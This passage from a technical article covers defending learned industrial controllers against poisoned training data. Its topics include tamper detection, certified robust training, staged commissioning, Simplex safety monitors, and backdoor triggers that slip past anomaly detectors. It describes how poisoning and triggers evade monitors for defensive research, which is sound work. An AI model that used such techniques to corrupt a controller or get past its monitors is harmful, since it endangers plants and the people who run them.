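where q must be larger than the number of state variables. For the tank, q = 2 gives seven steps. The stretch can be anywhere in the file, and the operator does not need to know where. It doesn't matter how many sensors the attacker altered outside it. The inputs do have to vary enough, so the operator adds a small random signal to them during the experiment.

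The simulated plant in the 2025 paper had 20 state variables and five sensors, four of them altered outside the clean stretch. In 30 trials at each stretch length, the method detected the tampering once the clean stretch reached about 20 steps and identified the altered sensors once it reached about 75. The formula guarantees detection only at 146 steps or more, because it covers the worst case. *Data-Driven Identification of Attack-free Sensors in Networked Control Systems* (2023) took the reverse approach, using clean stored records to find trustworthy live sensors. In the same simulations, that method needed the clean stretch to be at the start of the file, and it missed an attack designed with knowledge of the plant.

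These results are for data without noise. With noise, all six numbers in the tank's blocks would vary freely, so the count would be six with or without tampering. The search for the altered sensors also tries every combination, which is 32 for five sensors and about a billion for 30. Most importantly, if someone altered the file from beginning to end, there is no boundary between clean and altered data to find. The 2025 paper therefore warns that "no attack detected" does not certify a clean file.

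An early version of that paper stated that enough redundancy among the sensors would expose tampering even without a clean stretch or known relations. The tank is a counterexample, because either of its sensors alone determines the state, yet the altered file looks clean.

### Rebuilding the suspect records

Live measurements can supply the clean data that the file lacks. Shinohara and colleagues use them in Secure DeePC, a version of data-enabled predictive control. At each step, the ordinary method finds weighted combinations of old records that match the plant's recent behaviour. Each combination predicts what a sequence of inputs would do, and the controller picks the one with the lowest cost that respects all limits. The secure version proceeds in stages:

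1. The controller starts with the protected records only. It enforces limits on the protected measurements and adds a small random signal to its inputs.
2. It collects live readings from all sensors, including those whose stored records are suspect. Once the inputs have varied enough, it calculates a formula that gives each suspect sensor's reading from recent inputs and protected readings.
3. It applies this formula to the protected part of the old file, which gives the values that the suspect sensors must have shown at the time. Any difference from the stored values is tampering.
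4. It replaces the suspect records with the reconstructed ones and from then on enforces every limit.

Suppose the tank's live gauge shows 300 kilopascals at a temperature of 100, so the pressure is 3 times the temperature. A stored temperature of 80 should then have a pressure of 240 kilopascals. The file has 160, so someone subtracted 80 from the pressure. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the live readings come from outside the file.

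After the switch, the controller performs as well as one with an exact model of the plant, provided that several conditions hold:

- The plant is linear, has no noise and has not changed since the original experiment.
- The live readings are genuine.
- The inputs and protected measurements are enough to determine the state.
- The stored inputs varied enough.
- At the switch and at every later step, some choice of inputs satisfies all the limits.

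Shinohara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pendulum. They protected the records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle, but not the record of the cart's speed. The attacker subtracted the position from the speed in all 120 stored samples. Under ordinary data-enabled predictive control, the cart and pendulum moved further and further from their targets in all 20 trials. A controller that used only the protected records followed its targets well but broke the speed limit, which it could not take into account. Secure DeePC broke the speed limit slightly at the start and then stayed within every limit.

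The inputs are certain to have varied enough after 39 steps, or 3.9 seconds. Recording a completely new dataset would have taken at least 67 steps, so reusing the old records saved less than three seconds here. The saving is larger for a controller that plans further ahead.

An engineer could have caught this alteration without the method. A cart standing still one metre from the centre would have a recorded speed of −1 metre per second, while the protected position record showed no movement. The simulation, however, assumes a designer who does not know that the third column is a speed.

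The conditions are harder to meet at a real plant. If gas has leaked from the tank since the experiment, the multiple has changed and the method will raise a false alarm. Noise makes an exact reconstruction impossible, though a change as large as the one in the tank would still stand out. Noise also requires a stronger test signal than the simulation's, which was at most a ten-thousandth of a newton. The most serious gap is that an attacker could falsify the live gauge in the same way as the file. The gauge would then show 200 at a true pressure of 300, the reconstruction would match the stored values, and the controller would exceed the limit without detecting it. Shinohara and colleagues leave such combined attacks to future work.

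### What each protection proves

"Protected" has so far meant that an attacker cannot alter the record. In practice operators combine several measures, each of which supports a different claim:

| Protection | What a passed check supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature made in the sensor | This device produced this value, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the value was right, and whether someone stole the key |
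| Separate storage | Nobody changed one copy without the other | Changes made before the copies separated |
| Independent sensor | Two devices agree about the physical quantity | Interference that affects both |
| Secret test signal | The readings respond to the inputs of this experiment | Alterations that preserve the response |

A sensor that signs its data uses its secret key to compute a code from each reading, the time and a running count. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and changing a stored temperature from 0.75 to 0.76 makes the check fail. The running count also exposes deleted rows, which protects the rare episodes that a neural controller needs.

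A valid signature does not show that the sensor's reading was correct. If someone holds a lamp to a thermometer or changes its calibration, the device will sign the false temperature. Similarly, the NSA says that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, do not establish whether the content is "true".

Readings should be signed at the sensor, because a signature added when they reach the historian cannot reveal tampering on the cable or network before that point. If a sensor is too old to sign its own readings, the first digital device that receives them should do it. To check the processed file used for training, the analyst should rerun the cleaning script on the signed originals and compare the output with that file.

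Separate storage needs separate passwords and administrators, or one intruder can change both copies. The second copy also has to be made before the data reaches the historian, because a nightly backup of the historian will include any value that was false on arrival.

An independent sensor can check the step that signatures cannot cover, from the physical quantity to the first digital value. It should work on a different principle from the main sensor and use a different cable. Averaging over many readings reveals small, constant discrepancies. If two thermometers each have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the average difference over 200 readings has a typical error of 0.01 degrees, so a constant offset of 0.05 degrees is easy to see.

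Secret test signals, or watermarks, show whether the readings came from the experiment. Suppose the vessel from earlier runs under its usual controller, u = −0.8x, and the operator adds a secret random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the heater power at every step. From 200 genuine steps, the operator would estimate that each unit of this signal raises the next temperature by about 0.5 degrees, with a typical error of 0.035. If someone had replaced the readings with temperatures from another day, the estimated effect would be close to zero.

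The signal is secret only until someone can read the recorded inputs. An intruder who edits the archive after the experiment can read the signal from the file and preserve the response to it. Subtracting T from the tank's pressure preserves the response automatically, because the remaining 2T still rises and falls with the heater. A test signal is therefore most useful against live attackers who cannot see the inputs. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) considers a stronger live attacker who knows the plant, the controller and the alarm threshold exactly. Its defence combines active probing with a set of secure sensors, so it also depends on protected measurements.

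### What official guidance asks for

NSA's 2025 guidance on AI data security recommends keeping a signed ledger of all changes to the data, where users can add entries but not remove them. No single person can then alter the data unnoticed. The developer should verify the database's certificate before every training run and, if the check fails, stop the training and audit the whole database. The guidance also recommends signatures that will withstand quantum computers, which is sensible because an operator may need to recheck training records many years later.

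Some of the guidance's other advice protects control data less well. It suggests that abrupt, dramatic changes point to an attack and slow ones to natural drift. By that rule, a new heater would look like an attack, while the alteration that makes the vessel's heater seem 6 percent stronger might be missed. The guidance also advises buyers to require certification from data providers, but the certificate covers only "known compromised data", so a provider can sign it honestly after little checking.

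CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical plants, recommends that the plant's network push data out to the AI system, so that the AI system needs no permanent access to the plant. This makes it harder for an intruder in the training environment to reach the sensors and local controllers. The guidance also warns that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers plan more targeted damage. It suggests checking an AI system's output against alternative sources such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and the operators' senses.

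CISA gives priority to protecting engineering documents such as logic diagrams and schematics. Another reason to protect them is that they show how sensor readings relate to each other, which an analyst needs to know to detect a false data file and an attacker needs to know to make one plausible. For process measurements, CISA's guidance stresses secrecy, because temperatures and flow rates can reveal how a company works. Protecting the integrity of these measurements takes different tools, because encryption hides them from outsiders but doesn't stop an employee with editing rights from changing them.

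The CISA document focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but states that operators may also apply it to traditional statistical models. A supplier whose controller uses a least-squares fit therefore has no good reason to ignore it. The US attack taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2, helps define which attacks a protection covers. For example, signing training data helps against poisoning but not against hostile inputs during operation.

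### Which channels to protect first

Protecting every channel is often too expensive, as Shinohara and colleagues acknowledge. Their results suggest where to begin.

The recorded inputs come first, because the designer can cheaply keep a copy and Secure DeePC depends on them being genuine.

The next data to protect are all measurements with a hard safety limit. In the tank, this is the pressure, even if the controller's main task is to regulate the temperature.

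The protected measurements should also be enough to determine the whole state, and the number of sensors is a poor guide to whether they are. On the cart with the pendulum, the position sensor alone is enough in principle, because the swinging pendulum pushes the cart, which affects its position. The angle sensor alone is not enough, because the pendulum swings the same way wherever the cart is. An operator with one clean dataset can use it to test a proposed selection of sensors without a model of the plant.

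*Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) offers a way to rank the remaining channels. The security index of a sensor or actuator is the smallest number of components an attacker must control to attack it without leaving a trace in the measurements. Someone who secretly changes the tank's heater commands must also falsify the thermometer and the pressure gauge to hide the effect, so the heater's index is 3. Components with a low index need protection most. The paper shows how to compute the index from recorded data instead of a model, but the calculation assumes the records are genuine, so an operator should use data from a supervised experiment, not the suspect file.

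## Limiting the harm from tampering that the checks miss

A file can pass every check in use and still contain false records, especially in channels that the operator could not afford to protect. A designer who has to use such a file can still limit the harm, first by choosing a training method whose result a few false records cannot change much.

### Learning from a partly false file

Corruption-robust offline reinforcement learning aims to find a policy close to the best possible one even when an attacker has altered a share ε of the records. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that, for any learning method, the policy's total reward in the worst case falls short of the best possible by an amount at least proportional to dHε, where H is the number of steps in an episode and d is the number of features that describe a state and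 an action.

Suppose a policy for the heated vessel distinguishes five temperature ranges and four heater settings, which gives 20 combinations, so d is 20. In a file of 10,000 records, at least one combination has no more than 500. An attacker who can alter 1 percent of the file, or 100 records, can falsify a fifth of the records for that combination. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can raise its average reward by up to 0.2. With the full increase, another setting that is better by 0.1 looks worse by 0.1. But the same file could also be unaltered records from a different plant, so whichever setting the learner chooses is wrong for one of the two plants and loses 0.1 in reward per step.

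Better coverage limits the harm, but more records alone do not if the attacker can alter the same share of them. With 2,000 records of the rare combination instead of 500, the same 100 alterations would shift its average by at most 0.05. Zhang and colleagues also proved that when the records cover some situations poorly, no method can adapt to an unknown ε. The designer therefore has to assume a value for ε, and a wrong one weakens the guarantee.

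Under this limit, a method that faces 1 percent of false records can guarantee nothing useful once d reaches about 100, which seems to rule out neural controllers. Later work found conditions that help. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few features matter. Its bound depends on the number of those features, even when the total number of features exceeds the number of recorded trajectories. If the records cover only one good policy well, however, the bound shrinks with the square root of ε, so cutting the altered share from 1 percent to 0.01 percent reduces the possible loss only tenfold. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) extends the theory beyond linear models. Its method learns about as well as on clean data if the total corruption grows no faster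 than the square root of the number of records, so the share of corruption it can tolerate shrinks as the file grows.

Other methods are supported by tests rather than proofs. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) tests its method on a standard benchmark with 30 percent of the records corrupted, either at random or in the way that makes the recorded actions look worst to an already trained agent. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gives each record a weight, so that suspicious ones count for less when a policy learns to imitate the data. Such methods may well be worth using, but success against one kind of corruption does not guarantee success against another, and a method that sounds reasonable can make a controller worse, as TRIM did with the walking humanoid.

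### Separate policies that vote

A certificate is a computed guarantee for one controller. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) published the first practical certificates for offline reinforcement learning. They split the recorded trajectories into 50 parts, trained a policy on each part and let the policies vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part from its content alone, so a false trajectory cannot change how the others are assigned.

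If 34 policies vote to lower the vessel's heater and 12 vote to raise it, the margin is 22. Adding or removing one trajectory can change at most one policy, which reduces the margin by at most 2, so ten such changes cannot alter the decision. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old one is removed from one part of the data and the new one may be added to another. The decision is therefore safe against five replacements.

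Wu and colleagues also computed a lower limit on the total reward. Wherever the permitted tampering could change the result of the vote, their program follows every action that could win it, then finds the lowest total reward any of these paths leads to. This works only if the plant has no randomness and the controller chooses from a short list of actions. The number of branches grows so fast that the program could follow only short stretches of the test games.

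*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), removes these restrictions on the reward guarantee. The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for hiding any one person's data in a statistic. It adds random noise at each training step, so that a few altered records can change the probability of any training result only slightly. The table compares it with COPA on two video games, using the same learning algorithm. The last column gives the number of altered trajectories that could not change the chosen action, averaged over the steps of the game:

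| Game and training method | Average reward on clean data | Altered trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no added noise | 20.1 | No guarantee |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway, moderate noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway, strong noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout, no added noise | 385.4 | No guarantee |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout, moderate noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |
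| Breakout, strong noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |

The guarantee lowers the reward by about a fifth on Freeway and by up to 30 percent on Breakout. Moderate noise protects the average Freeway decision against tampering with 6 percent of the 976 trajectories in the file, but it protects the average Breakout decision against tampering with only 0.2 percent of 3,648. The guarantee is much weaker against someone who edits single records after collection. On Breakout, with strong noise, it covers an average of 17.7 altered records out of 2 million, whereas the attack on world models by Hu and colleagues altered one record in ten. Averages also hide the steps that matter most, since a vessel's controller may have a large margin against tampering in routine operation and almost none when the vessel overheats.

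For the total reward, the guarantee has the form

reward after tampering ≥ e^(−λ)(J − bδ),

where J is the expected reward with clean data and b is the highest possible reward. The numbers λ and δ describe how far the permitted tampering can shift the odds of any training result, and they grow with the number of altered records. For example, if J is 80 out of 100, λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.001, the guaranteed reward is about 48.

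Liu and colleagues could guarantee at least half the average reward with 7.17 percent of the Freeway trajectories or 2.05 percent of the Breakout trajectories altered. They report 0.008 and 0.0075 percent for COPA. The comparison is hard to interpret because 0.008 percent of 976 trajectories is less than one trajectory, and COPA certified individual runs instead of an average. Half the average reward is also a weak guarantee for a machine, because a controller could earn it by working perfectly on half the runs and crashing on the others.

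Heater power is continuous, so the test most similar to the vessel's case is the one on a simulated running robot, whose actions are also continuous. The robot's average reward was 96.5 with ordinary training and 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at three levels of noise. Liu and colleagues certified the robot's total reward but not its individual actions.

### Bounding every controller that training could produce

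*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a range for each of the model's weights at every training step, without voting or added noise. Each range covers every value the weight could take under the permitted changes to the data, so the final ranges contain every model that training could have produced.

Such ranges would be especially useful in control, where a designer can combine them with knowledge of the plant. Suppose the method shows that the vessel's gain must lie between −1.2 and −0.4, no matter which of the permitted changes an attacker made. With the engineer's earlier ranges of 0.87 to 0.95 for a and 0.40 to 0.55 for b, the closed loop then lies between 0.21 and 0.79. The engineer therefore knows, without finding the false records, that the loop is stable for every combination of these values.

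Computing ranges narrow enough to be useful is difficult. On a toy classifier with ten weights and 128 training examples, Sosnin and colleagues allowed for one false label. One calculation took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7. The tightest calculation reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. Wide ranges mean that the method could not show that the model is safe, not that the model is unsafe.

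Voting certificates are improving too. COPA's rule assumes that one false trajectory can completely change the policy trained on it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how much tampering each voting model can withstand, which gives stronger guarantees when few models vote. It covers false labels in image classification, so nobody can yet apply it directly to a controller.

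All these certificates depend on a limit on the tampering. Someone who reverses every temperature in the vessel's file has altered every record, so no certificate for 6 percent of the trajectories applies. Wu and colleagues warn against blind trust in certificates when an attacker can change many records or the training program. The limit has to be based on evidence about access to the data, such as separate storage for different batches. A certificate also covers only the difference between what training would produce with and without the tampering, so it may guarantee a poor controller if clean data would have led to one.

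### Trials on something the file did not shape

Testing the finished controller can catch some of the tampering that exceeds these limits. The test needs a plant that does not depend on the suspect records, because the wrong gain of +0.8 performs perfectly in any simulator fitted to the reversed temperatures. A simulator built from physical equations can also pick up the error, since engineers often adjust the coefficients until the results match the historian. The person vetting the controller should therefore ask where each coefficient came from. For the vessel, the mass of water and the heater's rating are enough to build a crude simulator that exposes the wrong sign at the first step.

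CISA recommends testing in increasingly realistic stages. Operators start on test equipment, where simple simulations let them repeat tests quickly. They then move to realistic systems outside production, including hardware-in-the-loop setups, in which the real control device runs against a simulated plant. The system should enter production for further tests only after enough of this testing. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up the work when the tests don't need to model physical effects. A search for poisoning does need to model them, because the reversed sign shows only when the heater affects a temperature.

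A guarded rig is a real plant on which failure does little harm. The vessel could hold plain water, with a limit on heater power and a separate thermostat that shuts the heater off.

On the rig or in an independent simulator, an engineer should also measure the stability margin, which is how much the loop can change before it becomes unstable. The loop is stable for gains down to −3.8, so the intended gain of −0.8 could grow 4.75-fold before the loop became unstable. The poisoned gain of −3.6 from the earlier table also gives a stable loop, but a heater only 6 percent stronger than expected would make it unstable. A delay would also make the poisoned loop unstable. If the controller acts on the previous temperature instead of the current one, the spectral radius is 1.34 with the poisoned gain and 0.63 with the intended one.

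The engineer must measure the margin on the rig, because a margin computed from the suspect model can be wrong. With b = 0.25, the false estimate that produced the gain of −3.6, the gain appears to have room to double. On the rig, the temperature starts to swing when the engineer raises the controller's commands by 10 percent.

### Commissioning in stages

Operators can first run the new controller on the production plant with its commands scaled down to a small fraction of full strength. At a tenth of full strength, the wrong gain of +0.8 becomes +0.08, and the vessel's temperature error is multiplied by 0.94 at each step, so the loop is still stable. The correct gain of −0.8 becomes −0.08 and gives a factor of 0.86. At a quarter of full strength, the wrong gain would bring the factor to 1, and the error would stop shrinking. If the operator starts each test at a tenth of full strength and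 5 degrees above the target, about 2.7 degrees of error should remain after ten steps with the wrong controller, 1.1 with the correct one and 1.7 with no control. Noise adds an uncertainty of about 0.2 degrees, so one short run is enough to show that the wrong controller is slowing the return to the target, well before it can cause a runaway.

This works because the vessel settles by itself. A plant that needs control to stay stable would become unstable under a weak controller, even a correct one. For such a plant, the operator can keep the old controller running and add to its command a small fraction of the difference between the new controller's command and the old one's. In both cases, each stage needs a written condition for moving on and another for going back.

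### Why trials rarely find a rare trigger

Trials are good at finding a controller that is always wrong, but they can miss a backdoored one, which is wrong only when its trigger appears. After 300 independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A trigger that occurs by chance in one run out of 10,000 has a 3 percent chance of appearing in 300 runs. Even a very low failure rate is little protection, because an attacker chooses when the trigger appears.

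Some triggers never occur by chance. *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023) describes triggers made from combinations of pump and valve states that were absent from normal operation. They were used against an attack detector for a water network with 11 pumps and 5 valves. If each pump and valve has only two states, there are 65,536 combinations, even without varying the tank levels or the order of events. Routine trials would test only the few combinations that operators use.

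The same fact suggests a defence. A simple rule could take the learned controller out of service whenever a combination appears that is not in the plant's trusted logs. This would cause some unnecessary interruptions and would not stop a trigger made of ordinary values, but nobody would have to guess the trigger in advance.

### How much time a live comparison leaves

Once the controller is running, the model behind its design becomes useful evidence even if it is false. The records may be poisoned, but the live temperatures come from the real vessel, and the two disagree. With the reversed sign, the design model predicts that each deviation will halve. On the real vessel it grows by 30 percent. Starting from a deviation of 1 degree and leaving out the noise, the monitor would see:

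| Step | Deviation | Predicted deviation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 2.86 | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 3.71 | 1.43 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 4.83 | 1.86 | 2.97 |
| 7 | 6.27 | 2.41 | 3.86 |

If 5 degrees is the safety limit, the vessel passes it after seven steps, or seven minutes if each step takes a minute. The first difference is already eight times the standard deviation of the noise. An alarm threshold of 0.4 degrees would catch it, but noise alone would exceed that threshold about 33 times a year. Requiring two alarms in a row nearly eliminates these false alarms and delays detection by one step.

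The second alarm then comes at step 2. If switching takes one more step, another controller takes over at step 3, when the deviation is 2.2 degrees. For this vessel, the simplest safe replacement holds the heater at its normal setting and lets the temperature settle by itself. It works whichever way the heater's sign is recorded. It could take over as late as step 6 and still bring the deviation down from 4.83 to 4.34 degrees, so the operator has three steps to spare.

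For other cases, the number of steps before a deviation x reaches a limit L in a loop that multiplies it by ρ is

ln(L/x) / ln|ρ|, rounded up.

With ρ = −1.1, the growing swings leave 17 steps from a deviation of 1. But if a disturbance pushes the reversed vessel to 3 degrees, only two steps remain, and the two-alarm rule is too slow. The monitor therefore also needs a limit on the temperature itself.

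That limit must allow for the worst command the controller could give in the next step. Suppose the heater can go at most 4 units above or below its normal setting. If the current deviation is x degrees, the upper ends of the engineer's ranges and 0.3 degrees for noise give a next deviation of at most 0.95x + 0.55 × 4 + 0.3. This stays below 5 if x is at most 2.6. Handing over as soon as the deviation passes 2.6 degrees therefore keeps the vessel safe against any command from the learned controller, except when noise is unusually large, which is rare.

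The comparison with the design model can miss tampering. It reveals little while the deviation is close to zero, and a backdoor may produce no difference until its trigger appears. Like Secure DeePC, the comparison also fails if someone falsifies the live readings to match the records. A controller designed by a direct method has no model to compare, but an engineer can fit one to the same file. A trained world model already makes the predictions needed for the comparison, and Hu and colleagues found that poisoning raised the error in those predictions.

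### Handing over to a simple controller

In this arrangement, called a Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the plant, a monitor watches it, and a simple verified controller stands by. *GURU* (2026) traces the pattern to work by Sha in 2001 and describes its spread to flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller only has to keep the plant safe or bring it back to safety, even if it lacks the complex one's other abilities.

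Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system for a real pendulum that a motor balances upright. A neural network with 769 weights normally did the balancing, and a linear controller designed from the pendulum's equations served as the backup. The researchers estimated the region of states from which the linear controller could recover and gave every state an index, with 1 at the edge of the region. A monitor checked the index every 2 milliseconds and switched to the linear controller when the index passed 1. When a strong push sent the pendulum towards a fall, the linear controller brought it back, and the network resumed once the index fell below 0.1.

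An error in the recovery region is the most dangerous fault in such a design, because the monitor would then wait too long. Nesti and colleagues tested points along the region's edge in simulation, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5 percent, and found no state that the linear controller failed to recover. They acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee, and that a full guarantee requires the monitor to predict one step ahead, as in the vessel's limit of 2.6 degrees. They left out this prediction to save computing time and relied on their cautious estimate of the region.

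Their safe software runs separately from the network, which has no direct access to the motor or the angle sensors. An intruder in the network's software therefore can't block the handover. The separation adds delay to each exchange with the network. The slowest exchange took 3.98 of the available 4 milliseconds, so the monitor also treats a late answer as a fault.

A single cautious region makes the monitor interrupt a good controller too often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use several standby controllers and compute the safe regions for the current situation. In their tests, this kept a mobile robot safe despite injected faults and with a main controller trained by imitation. If engineers compute such regions from recorded data, that data needs as much protection as the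 standby controller's design.

Automatically returning control to the learned controller suits a brief disturbance, such as the push on the pendulum, but not a poisoned controller. Suppose the vessel's learned controller regains control whenever the deviation falls below 0.5 degrees. After a handover at 2.86 degrees, the deviation takes 17 steps to fall below that threshold. The learned controller then takes about seven steps to push the deviation past 2.6 degrees again. Because the deviation never reaches 5 degrees, nobody may notice that the same failure recurs every 24 steps. The monitor should count handovers and keep the learned controller off after the second or third, until someone has found the cause. If the live readings are trustworthy, they can also help reconstruct the suspect records, as in Secure DeePC.

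CISA likewise asks operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and to include this bypass in their safety procedures. It warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand, so they need to practise the handover. A person might be able to take manual control of the vessel within a few minutes, but no one could take over the pendulum by hand.

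A safety monitor will not detect a controller poisoned to waste energy, so someone has to compare the new controller's energy use with the old one's under similar conditions.

### Detectors that learn the wrong normal

Many industrial monitors are neural networks that learn to reproduce normal readings and raise an alarm when live readings differ too much from the reproduction. Pumps wear and processes change, so operators retrain the monitors on recent data. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who controls sensor readings can exploit this retraining to make the monitor accept a later attack as normal, even though the retraining used only data that had raised no alarm. The paper assumed an attacker who knew the monitor in full, and found that the plant's own feedback makes the manipulation harder.

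The backdoor that Walita and colleagues studied required less knowledge of the plant. With their best version, the detector flagged an average of 19 percent of the attack readings when the trigger was present, 48 percentage points less than when it was absent.

If the monitor and the controller learn from the same suspect records, one intrusion can corrupt both. Two networks trained on the vessel's reversed temperatures would both indicate that an overheated vessel needs more heat, and their agreement would look like confirmation. *GURU* describes the same problem with software faults, which affect every identical copy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor for this reason. But a different algorithm alone does not help against poisoning, because it can learn the same reversed relationship from the same records.

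The independence has to reach back to where the numbers come from:

| Part of the safety system | Source to avoid | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Standby controller | The file used for the learned controller | Physical equations, or the old controller with its own history |
| Temperature limit | The highest value in the historian | The vessel's rating |
| Live reading for the monitor | The sensor channel that may be compromised | A separate, protected thermometer |
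| Learned detector | Recent data that nobody has checked | Protected records from supervised operation |

Retraining also needs a fixed outer limit that it cannot change. If each monthly update may raise an alarm threshold by 5 percent, the threshold can double in 15 months without any single change looking large. Operators should keep the first approved detector and compare each new version with it, not only with last month's. They should also run both on a fixed set of known faults stored offline. If the new version misses a fault that the first one detected, they should hold the update until an engineer can explain why.
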